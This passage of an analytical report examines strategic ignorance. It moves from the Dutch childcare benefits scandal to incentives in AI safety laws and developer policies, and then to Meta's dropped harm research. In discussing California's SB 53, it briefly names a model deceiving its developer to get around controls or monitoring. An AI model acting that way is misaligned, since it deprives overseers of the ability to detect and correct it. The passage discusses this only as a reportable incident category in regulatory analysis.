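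On 8 March 2017 the Council of State, the highest administrative court for benefit cases, rejected Toeslagen's appeal against one of these parents. It held that Toeslagen had acted without due care and had broken the rules on suspending payments. According to Toeslagen's director at the time, the court had until then always upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the benefit rules.

Palmen wrote her memo two days later. She thought Toeslagen had a strong case against the agency at first but ruined it by using the wrong legal ground and breaching several legal principles. She advised the managers to uphold the parents' complaints and compensate them through a settlement. She also asked how the office had been able to stop benefits for 300 people without work instructions, and described its conduct as *laakbaar*, or reprehensible. She warned that the matter would escalate to the state secretary,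 the junior minister responsible, if the managers did not accept the Ombudsman's recommendations.

One manager replied that the effects of "our uncoordinated action" were shocking and that this would become an exceptionally big issue. The same manager proposed changing a passage in which Palmen had written that she had not been involved in the decision to appeal and would have advised against it. The version that went to the director left out her lack of involvement and said instead that Toeslagen could or should have made a different choice.

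### What the managers did with it

The management team discussed the memo briefly on 14 March, at an away day with no fixed agenda. The memo had no date, addressee or signature, and nobody sent it to the team's secretary, who would have filed it. The minutes record the lost court case and the decision to set up a working group, but do not mention the memo.

The managers told PwC that they had followed up the memo, which is partly true. They reviewed their procedures, and the working group opened talks with a lawyer for some parents. But they rejected the settlement Palmen had proposed, because parents would have given up their right to appeal and might have been entitled to more. Instead, they offered to recalculate each parent's benefit if the parent could prove entitlement. The lawyer objected that Toeslagen had left earlier documents unprocessed and disputed what counted as proof. She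 wanted a settlement for the whole group, with extra compensation, and Toeslagen replied that the law did not allow one. The talks stalled in June, and an attempt to revive them failed in September.

The managers' concern about appeal rights was reasonable, but their alternative kept the demand for proof that had caused much of the trouble. In written answers that the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, published in January 2021, the government agreed that acting on the memo could have spared the roughly 300 parents much suffering. It later told parliament that it deeply regretted the failure to follow the advice.

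The director did not show the memo to the director-general, who headed the tax administration, citing a wish to wait for the Ombudsman's findings. The Ombudsman made much the same criticism in an August 2017 report, but PwC found no sign that the memo left Toeslagen before June 2019. Palmen had changed jobs in May 2017, partly because she disagreed with where managers had placed her post in the organization.

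By the working test, this was disregard, because the managers had asked for an analysis, received it and understood it. They were not avoiding knowledge of what had gone wrong in CAF-11. But they did not know whether Toeslagen had treated parents in other fraud investigations the same way. Finding out could have led to many more claims, and the ministry did not ask its auditors to look into it until March 2019. Not asking sooner might have been strategic ignorance, but there is no evidence that anyone in 2017 considered a wider check and rejected it.

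### The week the memo resurfaced

Early in 2019 a new team leader at Toeslagen asked for the audit file on CAF-11 and learned that none existed. The team leader went through more than 1,000 scattered documents, many of them duplicates, and concluded that the evidence had not justified stopping the parents' benefits. On 4 June senior officials reported this to the state secretary, Menno Snel, who asked whether anyone had raised doubts before. A legal coordinator left the room to phone Palmen, who sent the memo at 12:20.

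Officials then tried to find out who had received the memo in 2017. One of them searched for it in Digidoc, the ministry's document system, but didn't find it, and emailed the memo to a colleague to ask whether the ministry had ever received it. The next morning, after the colleague said they didn't know the memo, the official asked that nobody spread it further or save it in Digidoc. Three minutes later, the official repeated the request with "not" in capitals.

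The official told PwC that the aim was to keep the search clean. If somebody had saved the memo that morning, a later searcher might have thought the ministry had held it since 2017. That makes sense during a search, but it doesn't explain why nobody filed the memo afterwards with a note of when it arrived. Another reason in the emails was that the memo was an internal Toeslagen document and should stay there. In January 2021 one of the recipients wrote that it was now clear the memo had been deliberately kept out of the ministry's archives.

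There is also evidence against a cover-up. That week officials wrote a set of briefing sheets, and sheet 6 mentioned the memo and its charge of reprehensible conduct. They emailed a draft of the set to the director-general and to the secretary-general, the ministry's most senior official, and archived that draft on 11 June with a note to Snel. But the original sheet 6 was missing from the set by 7 June, and PwC found no clear explanation. Officials said the memo no longer seemed relevant because the court and the Ombudsman had already made its main points, the team leader's findings went further, and the memo had never reached the top of the organization.

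Sheet 6 also became less accurate as officials revised it. In the first version they described a memo to the management team, but in the last they wrote that the team had neither scheduled nor discussed it. The managers who had discussed it told PwC that nobody had asked them about it. The director-general telephoned the former director on 4 June, but they did not talk about the memo. An action list included the task of establishing exactly who had discussed it, and on 8 June somebody marked that task as finished. PwC could not find out who had done so or what they had learned. Later that month officials planned to invite internal dissenters, including Palmen, but she says nobody contacted her.

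This comes closer to strategic ignorance than anything in 2017. Officials had written down a question that they could have answered with a telephone call, and the answer would have shown that managers had received a clear warning two years earlier. But the officials were working late into the night on a letter to parliament and a plan to compensate the parents, so overload is at least as plausible an explanation. The government later confirmed to the Tweede Kamer that nobody had kept minutes of the meetings.

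PwC found no evidence that Snel, the finance minister Wopke Hoekstra, the secretary-general or the director-general received the memo itself. Snel said he had probably not read the draft sheets, and wondered why such an important memo had never been given official status. The secretary-general did not remember reading sheet 6. The director-general confirmed that officials had discussed it on 5 June, and so at least knew that a critical memo existed.

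On the evening of 4 June the secretary-general raised a separate concern that a former Toeslagen manager had destroyed a file on CAF-11. The director-general replied that this had happened during a clean-up to comply with privacy law. The secretary-general thought the destruction could look like a cover-up and wanted someone outside the tax administration to investigate. The ministry's integrity office made a preliminary inquiry, which the director-general closed because the allegation was too vague and nothing pointed to targeted destruction.

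### Why later searches missed the memo

Several people looked for documents about CAF-11 before the memo became public:

| Date | Search or request | Why it did not produce the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2018 | Internal auditors searching Toeslagen's shared drive | They searched file and folder names, and the memo was in mailboxes, on Palmen's personal drive and in a paper file |
| July 2019 | Freedom of information request by the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, answered in November | It asked for advice to the political leadership, and the memo was addressed to Toeslagen's managers |
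| March 2020 | Government audit service | The memo arrived three days before publication and added nothing about when senior officials knew |
| August 2020 | Parliamentary committee | It asked for documents that had reached the deputy director-general or someone more senior |

Each of the last three decisions is defensible on its own, but together they had a perverse effect. Because the managers had not passed the memo upwards in 2017, it fell outside inquiries into what the people above them knew. In an invented example, a management team receives 20 warnings and forwards two. An inquiry limited to warnings that reached the top will find two, or none if the managers forward none.

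Palmen herself sent the memo to the ministry in August 2020, after it invited staff to submit anything relevant to the committee. It was one of 31 such documents. The official collecting them saw a dilemma, because the committee might later ask why it had not received papers that would have helped it understand events. A director at the ministry decided, with the secretary-general's agreement, to supply only what the committee had formally demanded. (The director did not have the documents at that point, according to the director's own account and later emails.)

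The memo came out because draft sheet 6, which mentioned it, had survived. Members of parliament noticed the reference and asked for the memo in October 2020. The ministry sent a redacted copy on 20 October and a nearly complete one on 4 December, after the committee's public hearings. In *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2020), the Christian Democrat MP Pieter Omtzigt complained that the advice had been kept from almost everyone. Renske Leijten, a Socialist MP, told the Tweede Kamer that a cover-up had nearly succeeded.

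The committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice", 2020), covered the whole period since the benefit began. In his speech presenting the report, *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (2020), the committee's chairman said that ministers and senior officials had had several opportunities to prevent, reduce or repair the harm to parents. The government's auditors had already concluded that senior officials knew of the problems by February 2014. If so, they could not blame their inaction on never having seen Palmen's memo.

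Parliament then held a full inquiry, which presented its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), in February 2024. In the debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening*, the opposition MP Luc Stultiens said the report's main message was that a similar scandal could happen tomorrow. He listed the Palmen memo among the warnings that officials had ignored, so his account also describes disregard. By then, Palmen had become the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents.

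### Officials' "personal policy views"

The redactions in the first copy reflected a long-standing practice. The Dutch constitution requires ministers to give members of parliament the information they ask for unless that would conflict with the interest of the state. In 2002 the government argued that this exception could cover "personal policy views" in internal documents, meaning officials' opinions, recommendations, conclusions and supporting arguments. It borrowed the category from freedom of information law, which did not apply to parliament's requests. The press later called the practice the Rutte doctrine after Mark Rutte, the prime minister, although it was older than his government.

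There are serious reasons to withhold officials' advice. Officials who expect their advice to be published may be less willing to contradict a minister, and members of parliament could play officials and ministers off against each other. The government said that parliament should still receive all the relevant facts and arguments behind a policy. But facts and opinions are hard to separate in legal advice. Palmen's statement that Toeslagen had used the wrong legal ground was a conclusion, and it was also what a member of parliament most needed to know.

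Blacking out officials' advice therefore limited what anyone could prove a minister had known. For example, officials might send a minister a note that describes a scheme and advises that it is unlawful. If the advice is blacked out, parliament can prove that the minister received the note, but not that it contained a warning. The minister has the advice, so withholding it is concealment from parliament, whatever the legal justification.

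Officials could also apply the exemption for policy views with little thought. When RTL Nieuws made its request, the ministry released the note to Snel without the draft briefing sheets attached to it. PwC quotes a reviewer who wrote that they did not have the attachments, but that the exemption applied because these were drafts.

On 15 January 2021, in its response to the committee's report, the government said it would no longer withhold information from parliament on this ground. It also promised that whenever it sent parliament a bill, letter or policy paper, it would publish the internal notes ministers had used to make their decisions. That promise would not have led the government to publish Palmen's memo in 2017, because no minister had used the memo. But a member of parliament who knew of it could have asked for it, and would have had a stronger claim to an unredacted copy.

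Publishing more advice could also lead officials to write less of it down, as some General Motors employees did when they thought the company's lawyers disliked notes. The government acknowledged that officials who voice criticism would need protection and promised to study the effects on their work. The freedom of information law that took effect in 2022 still protects officials' personal policy views in internal documents, but facts, forecasts and policy alternatives do not count as personal views.

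### The fraud register and its privacy assessment

From 2013 the tax administration kept a register of possible fraud called the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening* (FSV). Officials recorded suspicions in it, many of them unverified, about taxpayers and benefit claimants, and it eventually included about 270,000 people. Under European data protection law, an organization that plans high-risk processing of personal data must assess the risks and seek advice from its data protection officer, an internal supervisor. If the risks remain high, it must consult the national regulator.

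By early 2019 staff had drafted an assessment showing that FSV did not comply with the law. The administration did not switch the register off until February 2020, after journalists had begun asking about it. In April 2022 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the administration €3.7 million. The authority found that FSV had no legal basis or properly defined purpose, contained incorrect and outdated information, kept data too long and was poorly secured. It imposed €450,000 of the fine because the administration had waited more than a year to ask its data protection officer for advice on the assessment.

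Anyone who had read the draft and continued to use FSV was disregarding its findings. The delay in seeking the officer's advice looks more like strategic ignorance, and resembles the unfinished Clayton Utz draft in Australia. Staff had grounds for suspicion, the officer could have reviewed the assessment, and if the officer had confirmed its findings, the administration would have been under pressure to repair the register or shut it down. The fine shows that there was a delay, but not that anyone wanted to avoid the officer's answer, so evidence that the ignorance was deliberate is again missing.

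In July 2017, during an earlier investigation, the authority asked Toeslagen about claimants' second nationalities, and Toeslagen wrongly replied that it did not have that information. In July 2020 the authority concluded that Toeslagen had unlawfully processed dual nationalities and had used nationality in discriminatory ways, both in its risk model and in searches for organized fraud. The 2017 reply alone does not show whether Toeslagen lied, failed to check or was honestly mistaken about what the databases held.

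## How laws and company policies reward or punish AI developers for knowing

The European privacy rule that the Dutch tax administration broke with its fraud register requires organizations to assess the risks, whatever they expect to find. The result determines whether they must also consult the regulator. Anyone who wants to avoid that consultation has a reason to leave the assessment unfinished, but staying ignorant doesn't remove the duty to carry one out.

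The rules for AI developers are similarly mixed. Some duties depend on a fixed fact, such as a developer's revenue or the amount of computation used to train a model. Others depend on an event, such as the release of a model. The rest begin when the developer knows or concludes something, and only these reward it for not finding out. In the worked example, duties of this kind make a defect more expensive once the operator knows about it.

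### Three American state laws

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

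The duty to publish a framework depends on a developer's computation and revenue, so a developer can't escape it by declining to test. It could train a slightly smaller model to stay below the computation threshold, but that would be a way to avoid the rule without avoiding knowledge about the model.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state "within 15 days of discovering" it, wording that the legal database CounselStack also showed in May 2026. The law does not define "discovering". Suppose an engineer notices strange log entries on a Monday, her manager suspects an incident by Friday, and a review confirms it two months later. The developer could argue that the 15 days began with the review, which would let it extend the deadline by postponing the review.

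Three of the four types of incident involve actual harm, which outsiders will often notice. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It can occur without anyone being hurt, and the developer may hold the only evidence. A developer that monitors its models less closely will therefore discover fewer of these incidents and have fewer to report.

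Legislators removed part of this problem. Developers have to report a model's deception only if it occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so they can test for deception without having to report what they find. They still have a reason to avoid looking for it in everyday use, including use by their own staff.

Large developers must also send the state a regular summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If they make no assessment, they have nothing to summarize. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches this risk, so it would be hard to ignore it completely, but the law does not specify how often or how thoroughly to assess it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no specific standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic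 risks.

The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is stricter about ignorance. It exempts a statement only if it was made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely calls its model safe after skipping an obvious test may still break the law, which comes close to a constructive knowledge standard, where a party is treated as knowing what it should have known.

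The California Legislature also required large developers to give safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The rule works only if an employee makes a report, but it makes it harder for a warning to stay with middle managers, as Palmen's memo did for two years in the Dutch case.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's definitions but changes when the reporting deadline starts to run. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident after "a determination" that it has occurred, or after "learning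 facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has.

The second phrase means that a developer gains nothing by not writing down its conclusion. In the example of the strange log entries, the 72 hours would begin once the developer had enough facts, perhaps by Friday, even if the review never finished. A similar rule would have made it harder for Australian officials to treat the Clayton Utz draft as though it had never arrived. However, the 72 hours begin only after the developer learns the facts, and a developer that keeps no logs may never learn them.

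The amendment also removed two provisions that affect whether developers avoid learning about risks. The version signed in December covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes it. It also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, according to the National Law Review. Covering fewer events leaves developers with fewer findings to avoid, but the state also learns less. Removing the duty to keep test records has no similar benefit, because that duty would have discouraged developers from leaving things unwritten.

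Illinois passed the third law. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect in January 2027, with some duties delayed until 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps only New York's "reasonable belief" wording. From 2028 it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. This requirement depends on the date and the developer's size, so a developer can't delay the audit by having no suspicions.

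In all three states, the penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million cutoff. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. Each state also fines large developers that break their own published frameworks, which gives a developer a reason to promise few tests and describe its thresholds vaguely.

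### The European Union's AI Act

The EU relies much more on fixed facts. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes this threshold as "currently under review".

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider, usually the developer, to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". Knowing earlier only brings the notification forward, because the duty arises anyway once the model meets the condition. The Commission can also designate a model itself. A provider that thinks the presumption is wrong must supply "sufficiently substantiated arguments", so a lack of evidence counts against it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on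 AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July but left this wording unchanged.

Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers of models in this category to run evaluations that reflect the state of the art. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", in which testers try to make the model misbehave. None of the American laws contains a comparable duty. The Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, also includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm, so a provider can't limit its duties to the dangers it thought of.

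The Act also requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. To help them comply, the European Commission published a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the code must look for incidents in press reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give outsiders a clear way to report them. They have between 2 and 15 days to notify the authorities, depending on severity. A signatory therefore breaks its commitment if it only waits for others to report incidents.

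| | Begins with a fixed fact or date | Begins with release | Begins with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish and follow a framework | Publish a summary of risk assessments | Report an incident within 15 days of "discovering" it |
| New York (from 2027) | The same | The same | Report within 72 hours of "a determination" or of facts supporting "a reasonable belief" |
| Illinois (mostly from 2028) | The same, plus a yearly audit | The same | Report within 72 hours of facts supporting "a reasonable belief" |
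| EU | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, track incidents | | Notify early if the model will meet the condition, report incidents |

The drafters of the European code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the Act allows much larger fines than the states do, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose them for negligent breaches as well as intentional ones, so a provider can't defend itself just by proving that it didn't know.

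### Negligence and a proposed shield

The three state laws give victims no new right to sue, but they leave existing law in place. Someone harmed by an AI model can therefore still sue for negligence, arguing that the developer should have run a test that would have revealed the danger. The published frameworks may support that argument, because they show which tests other developers consider necessary.

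If a criminal used the model, the developer will probably argue that the criminal was responsible, and the New York State Senate expressly preserved that defence. In negligence cases, California allows punitive damages against a defendant that acted with "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety, which requires awareness of the danger. A developer can therefore have to pay far more in court if an internal report described the danger than if no such report existed.

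The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February 2026, would make the problem much worse. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally requires awareness of a risk, so the liability for an unknown defect in the worked example would fall from 30 to zero, while the liability for a known one could remain at 90. Not testing would then cost the developer nothing, while testing would still cost 13.

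Developers can also qualify under the bill by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. This would presumably give them a duty to test, so the shield would do less damage, but they can choose the other route instead.

### Thresholds a developer "cannot rule out"

Developers have also set duties for themselves. A typical safety framework lists capability thresholds, such as the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, and commits the developer to certain safeguards for any model that reaches one. If the safeguards apply only after a test shows that the model has reached the threshold, the developer has a reason to skip the test or run an easy one.

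A framework can reverse this by requiring safeguards unless the developer can rule out that the model has reached the threshold. In the worked example, there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, safeguards cost 40, any test costs 1, and the developer pays 30 on average for a danger it did not find. The weak test misses half of the dangerous models.

| Safeguards apply if the developer | No test | Weak test | Accurate test |
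|---|---|---|---|
| finds that the model reached the threshold | 9 | 11.5 | 13 |
| cannot rule out that it did | 40 | 11.5 | 13 |

Not testing is the cheapest course under the first rule but the most expensive under the second, the "cannot rule out" rule, because the developer has to pay for safeguards on every untested model. However, the weak test is still 1.5 cheaper than the accurate one if the developer may treat a pass as ruling the danger out. The second rule therefore replaces the temptation to skip tests with a temptation to choose undemanding ones.

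OpenAI has applied this reasoning to cyberattacks. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model whose dangerous capabilities reach the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity as a precaution.

OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra more than three weeks before it formally classified the model as Critical for cybersecurity. On 7 August, before the model's release, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached that level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level, according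 to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If OpenAI had waited for a definite finding before restricting work, its staff would have had a reason to leave the question unresolved.

The case is weaker evidence of what a developer would do if a finding were very expensive. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than a month after its first warning. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The classification restricted what OpenAI could sell and to whom, but it did not prevent the model's release. Such a finding may even help sales, since OpenAI also advertised Astra as the state of the art in cybersecurity.

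The approach also depends on somebody asking whether a model might be Critical. Taken literally, it would require a developer that has tested nothing to treat every model as Critical, because the developer could not rule anything out. In practice, staff decide which models are plausible candidates and how much evidence is enough to dismiss the possibility. They can avoid an unwelcome answer at that stage, before anyone has to say whether a threshold can be ruled out.

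### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A developer can also reduce its temptation to avoid a finding by limiting what the finding would require it to do. In earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies on published plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports.

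Under Anthropic's old pledge, a single evaluation could have stopped the company's main business for months while its competitors kept going, which gave everyone involved a strong reason to hope for a reassuring result. The revised policy makes a bad result much less damaging to the company, so its staff have less reason to avoid one. But a bad result may also have much less effect on what the company does.

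The value of the trade depends on whether the developer would have tested under the stricter rule. In the worked example, where repair costs 40 and prevents all the harm, the developer doesn't test and the average cost to everyone is 30. Suppose a milder policy requires only safeguards that cost 20 and prevent half the harm, and a developer that adopts them owes nothing for the remaining harm. Testing then costs the developer an average of 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7, compared with 9 for not testing, so it tests. The average cost to everyone falls to 1 + 0.3 × (20 + 50) = 22. But the milder policy makes things worse if the developer would have tested honestly under the strict one, because the average cost to everyone would then have been only 13. A pledge to pause is most valuable from a developer that would test even when it had reason not to.

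The condition about competitors also gives Anthropic a financial reason to avoid concluding that it has a significant lead, because it would then still consider pausing, which could be very expensive. Leads are hard to measure and easy to dispute, so a company that preferred not to reach this conclusion could usually avoid it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the policy for this reason, but outsiders cannot easily check whether a company is meeting a duty that depends on its own view of its rivals.

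Under California's SB 53, a large developer can revise its safety framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. After an unwelcome finding, a developer can therefore weaken the rule that attached consequences to it, though having to do so publicly is some deterrent.

### Required tests and outside evaluators

Mandatory testing is the most direct remedy, and the EU has adopted it. Requiring tests that reflect the "state of the art" avoids a fixed list that would soon be outdated, but leaves room to argue about what the phrase means. A developer that would rather not learn too much can run respectable tests while making little effort to draw out what the model can do. As the table above shows, developers still have an incentive to choose the weaker test even when skipping tests is very expensive.

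Outside evaluators have less reason to want a particular answer because a delayed release doesn't hurt them. The Illinois General Assembly has gone further on outside audits than any other state legislature. Its legislation requires auditors to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and bars them from having a financial interest in the developer. The developer can't make their fee depend on the result. Auditors must be given all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditors' report within 30 days of receiving it.

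These audits, however, check the developer's compliance rather than its models. An auditor has to say whether the developer has followed its framework, assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departures from the rules. If the developer promises only weak tests in its framework, the auditor may find that it complied in full by running them. Reviewers of the Post Office's Horizon system had a similar problem, because the questions they could answer were often not the most important ones.

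The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which encourages the kind of search for quiet advisers that Soraperra and colleagues observed. An auditing firm that wants to be hired again can see which kind of report its clients prefer, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. A public body could assign auditors instead, but it would need to find enough qualified people who don't already depend on the industry for work.

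Developers reasonably object to giving outsiders wide access, because a leaked model or a detailed account of how to misuse one could do great damage. Illinois therefore lets them restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to work on site. But these restrictions make it harder for an auditor to prove later what a developer showed them. The EU avoids some of these problems by letting the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, though the Commission will probably use that power only for selected models.

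### Liability and safe harbours

Courts could also hold a developer liable for dangers that a good test would have found. In the example, suppose a developer whose inadequate testing missed a danger had to pay 90, the same as if it had known. Not testing would cost 27 on average, the weak test 20.5 and the accurate test 13, so the developer would choose the accurate test without a regulator telling it which one to run.

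The main difficulty in judging whether a developer tested enough is hindsight. A court sees the one danger that materialized, while the developer had to choose among thousands of possible tests beforehand. If judges are too demanding, developers will spend heavily on tests meant mainly to look good in court, but if judges are too lenient, developers will again benefit from not knowing about flaws.

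Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. A developer worth $5 billion that causes $100 billion of harm can compensate its victims for at most 5% of it, far below the 43% that made testing worthwhile for the operator in the worked example. Liability is therefore least effective for the catastrophes the state laws address, unless developers must carry insurance or meet duties before the harm occurs.

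Safe harbours instead protect developers that report their own problems. Existing laws offer only limited protection. The three states exempt incident reports from public records requests but don't excuse the conduct the reports describe. In Illinois, developers must report incidents to the attorney general, the only official who can sue them for penalties. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm adds that it "remains to be seen" whether this will hold in practice.

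A broader safe harbour could waive fines for developers that promptly report and fix a problem. As with environmental audits, the protection should apply to penalties without making the findings secret. One objection is that careless developers would escape punishment by reporting first. Another is that they might report mostly trivial problems, as Pfaff and Sanchirico found with self-reported environmental violations.

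Waiving fines also does not reduce the cost of fixing the problem, which deters the operator in the worked example. For an AI developer facing a postponed release, a safe harbour may be too small an incentive to matter.

Protection from penalties could do more to encourage reporting of smaller incidents, where the fix is cheap and developers mainly fear embarrassment or a lawsuit. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists cases such as a $25.6 million AI-assisted scam and a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. The scam's losses were less than 3% of the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property damage under the state laws. Developers have little legal duty to report such cases to the states, but they might do so voluntarily if they were promised confidentiality as well as protection from penalties.

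## Whether AI developers have avoided evaluations or findings

AI developers have reasons to avoid some findings, but a motive meets only the fourth part of the working test. The other three parts require evidence about particular decisions, and that evidence varies in strength. Some conduct is established by company admissions or documents. Some is only alleged, by opponents in court or by former employees. Some is consistent with avoidance, but a developer with nothing to fear might have done the same.

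The fullest record concerns Meta, which develops AI models, although the disputes are about Facebook, Instagram and virtual reality (VR) products, not frontier models. The comparison is still useful because lawsuits have revealed internal messages about why the company did or did not study harm to its users.

### Research that Meta dropped

*Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were 'addictive,' documents show* (Duffy, 2026) reports that in autumn 2018 employees proposed a public audit of Facebook features that might encourage compulsive use. They suspected that some features built habits users did not want. They suggested working with outside experts such as Tristan Harris, the former Google ethicist, though some employees worried that he might call for changes the product teams would refuse to make. Meta never carried out the audit. A spokeswoman said that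 the company had done other research on the subject, which informed parental controls and default safety settings for teenagers.

The employees had a specific suspicion and a way to check it, which meets the first two parts of the test. The worry about Harris shows that some of them were thinking about consequences, but it concerns one reviewer and does not explain why the audit lapsed. The episode is therefore consistent with avoidance but does not establish it.

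In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happens when people stop using Facebook. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that people who stopped for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less. School districts suing Meta say that it then stopped further work and dismissed the results internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative". According to Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025), staff assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. One employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's treatment of its research on cigarettes.

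Meta agrees that it stopped the study but says the method was flawed. Its spokesman Andy Stone, quoted by LegalReader, described Mercury as a pilot that failed to overcome "expectation effects". This objection is serious because participants' expectations alone could produce an apparent benefit. Suppose 100 people give up Facebook for a week, and 60 of them have read that using it harms mental health. If those 60 report an improvement of 5 points only because they expected one, and the other 40 report none, the average improvement is 3 points even though giving up Facebook did nothing.

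The internal remark about a media narrative may be the same objection put more bluntly, since such expectations would come from press coverage. If so, Meta did not invent its explanation after the lawsuit. But a failed pilot shows only that one method did not work, and Meta still had a reason to ask the question.

Meta had the pilot results and did not publish them, which might be concealment or a sensible refusal to publish bad data. Its decision to stop the research should be judged separately. That decision could be strategic ignorance, but it is only alleged that Meta stopped because it feared the answer. The school districts also say that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Meta would have had more difficulty saying this if it had followed the pilot with a better study.

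The allegations about VR are more direct. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified at a hearing listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2025). They were among six current and former employees who said that Meta had its lawyers screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive safety research after Congress began scrutinizing the company in 2021. PhilSTAR Life's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports their claim that the legal team wanted to "establish plausible deniability". If their claim is accurate, the motive for strategic ignorance was almost explicit.

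Under US law, an online service that knows a user is under 13 generally needs a parent's consent to collect the child's data. A study of how many young children use a headset could therefore create legal duties that the company would not otherwise have.

Meta called the claims central to the hearing "nonsense", according to MyJoyOnline. It also said that the researchers had stitched a few examples into a false narrative, and that it had no blanket prohibition on research about children under 13. Savage (2025) rejects this account in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*. Sattizahn (2025), who worked at Meta for more than six years, also rejects it in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*. Meta could have had no blanket prohibition even if its lawyers stopped particular studies. The researchers also accused Meta of erasing data about the grooming of children, which would be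 concealment. All of the researchers' claims remain allegations.

### The lawyers' advice about research on teenagers

Four documents from another lawsuit show in more detail what Meta's lawyers did. The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 under its consumer protection law. Meta handed over the documents, then took them back, saying they contained legal advice. They date from between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of federal lawsuits over harm to young users.

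The judge in the District's case read the documents in private. Judge Yvonne Williams, in *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, describes them as messages between researchers about what lawyers had told them:

- Two concern advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew of teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them.
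- One concerns lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research into harm to teenagers' mental health, because of the risk in lawsuits.
- One concerns advice on a presentation about teenagers' exposure to harmful content, which researchers had planned to give to executives.

In October 2025 the judge ordered Meta to produce all four under the crime-fraud exception, the American counterpart of the English iniquity exception. She rejected two of the District's other arguments, including that Meta had given up its privilege when an executive publicly denied that the company hid unwelcome research.

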